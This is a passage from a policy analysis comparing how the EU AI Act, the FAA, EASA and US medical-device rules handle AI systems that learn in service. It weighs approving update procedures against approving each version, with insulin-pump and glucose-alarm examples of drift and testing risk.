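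The Act thus permits learning in service. But for many high-risk systems the provider does the assessment itself, so there may be no outside check of the planned changes. The provision also does not apply directly to certified aircraft. The Act leaves their approval to aviation law, and EASA's proposal is meant to carry over the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Learning in service | Updates by the developer |
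|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | No accepted method yet | Safety assurance for each version |
| EASA proposal | No route described in EASA's 2026 account | Evidence on how the developer manages changes; final rules pending |
| US medical devices | Allowed within the cleared function or an authorised plan | No new submission for changes within the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allowed within changes determined in advance | New assessment after a substantial modification |

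### Approving the procedure instead of each version

Change control plans raise the question of whether a regulator can approve a procedure once and then stop checking its results. Regulators have little alternative when a system learns continuously. They cannot review every adjustment that an insulin pump makes, for example, so they can either approve the rule for changing the pump or prohibit learning.

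Approving a procedure can also make slower updates safer. A manufacturer that has to wait months for each approval may leave a known fault in place or save up many changes for one large release. With an authorised plan, it can correct the fault as soon as the new version passes its tests. The plan also commits the manufacturer to acceptance criteria before it knows the test results.

The argument against approving an update procedure instead of each version is that the regulator judges the procedure by changes that somebody has imagined. If a pump's developers tested their procedure on data from adults, it may accept a version that harms small children. Reviewers who examined that version might notice the gap, but an automatic test would miss it every time. The developers also run the tests themselves and profit when a version passes. When versions differ between hospitals, a good record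 at one hospital is weaker evidence of safety at another.

Small losses can also build up. Suppose an approved alarm detects 95 of 100 dangerous drops in blood sugar, and the procedure accepts any new version that misses at most one more than its predecessor. Ten updates could each pass and still leave the alarm detecting only 85. If the procedure instead compares each version with the one the regulator approved, detection cannot fall below 94, provided the tests are accurate. US law guards against a related kind of drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes made under a plan.

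The chance of accepting at least one bad version grows with every update tested. A regulator that approves an update procedure should therefore limit the total chance of error, or the number of updates allowed before the next full review.

How much a regulator can safely delegate depends on the evidence behind the procedure. If one proof covers every permitted setting, or a separate cut-off works whatever the controller learns, reviewing each version adds little as long as the assumptions still hold. If safety depends on testing each new version, the regulator has more reason to oversee updates. It could require an outside laboratory to run the tests on data the developers have never seen. It could also receive the results for every update and suspend the plan if accidents or near misses increase. Approving each version is still better when an update can change behaviour in ways the tests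 were not designed to detect, as with a new version of a large language model.
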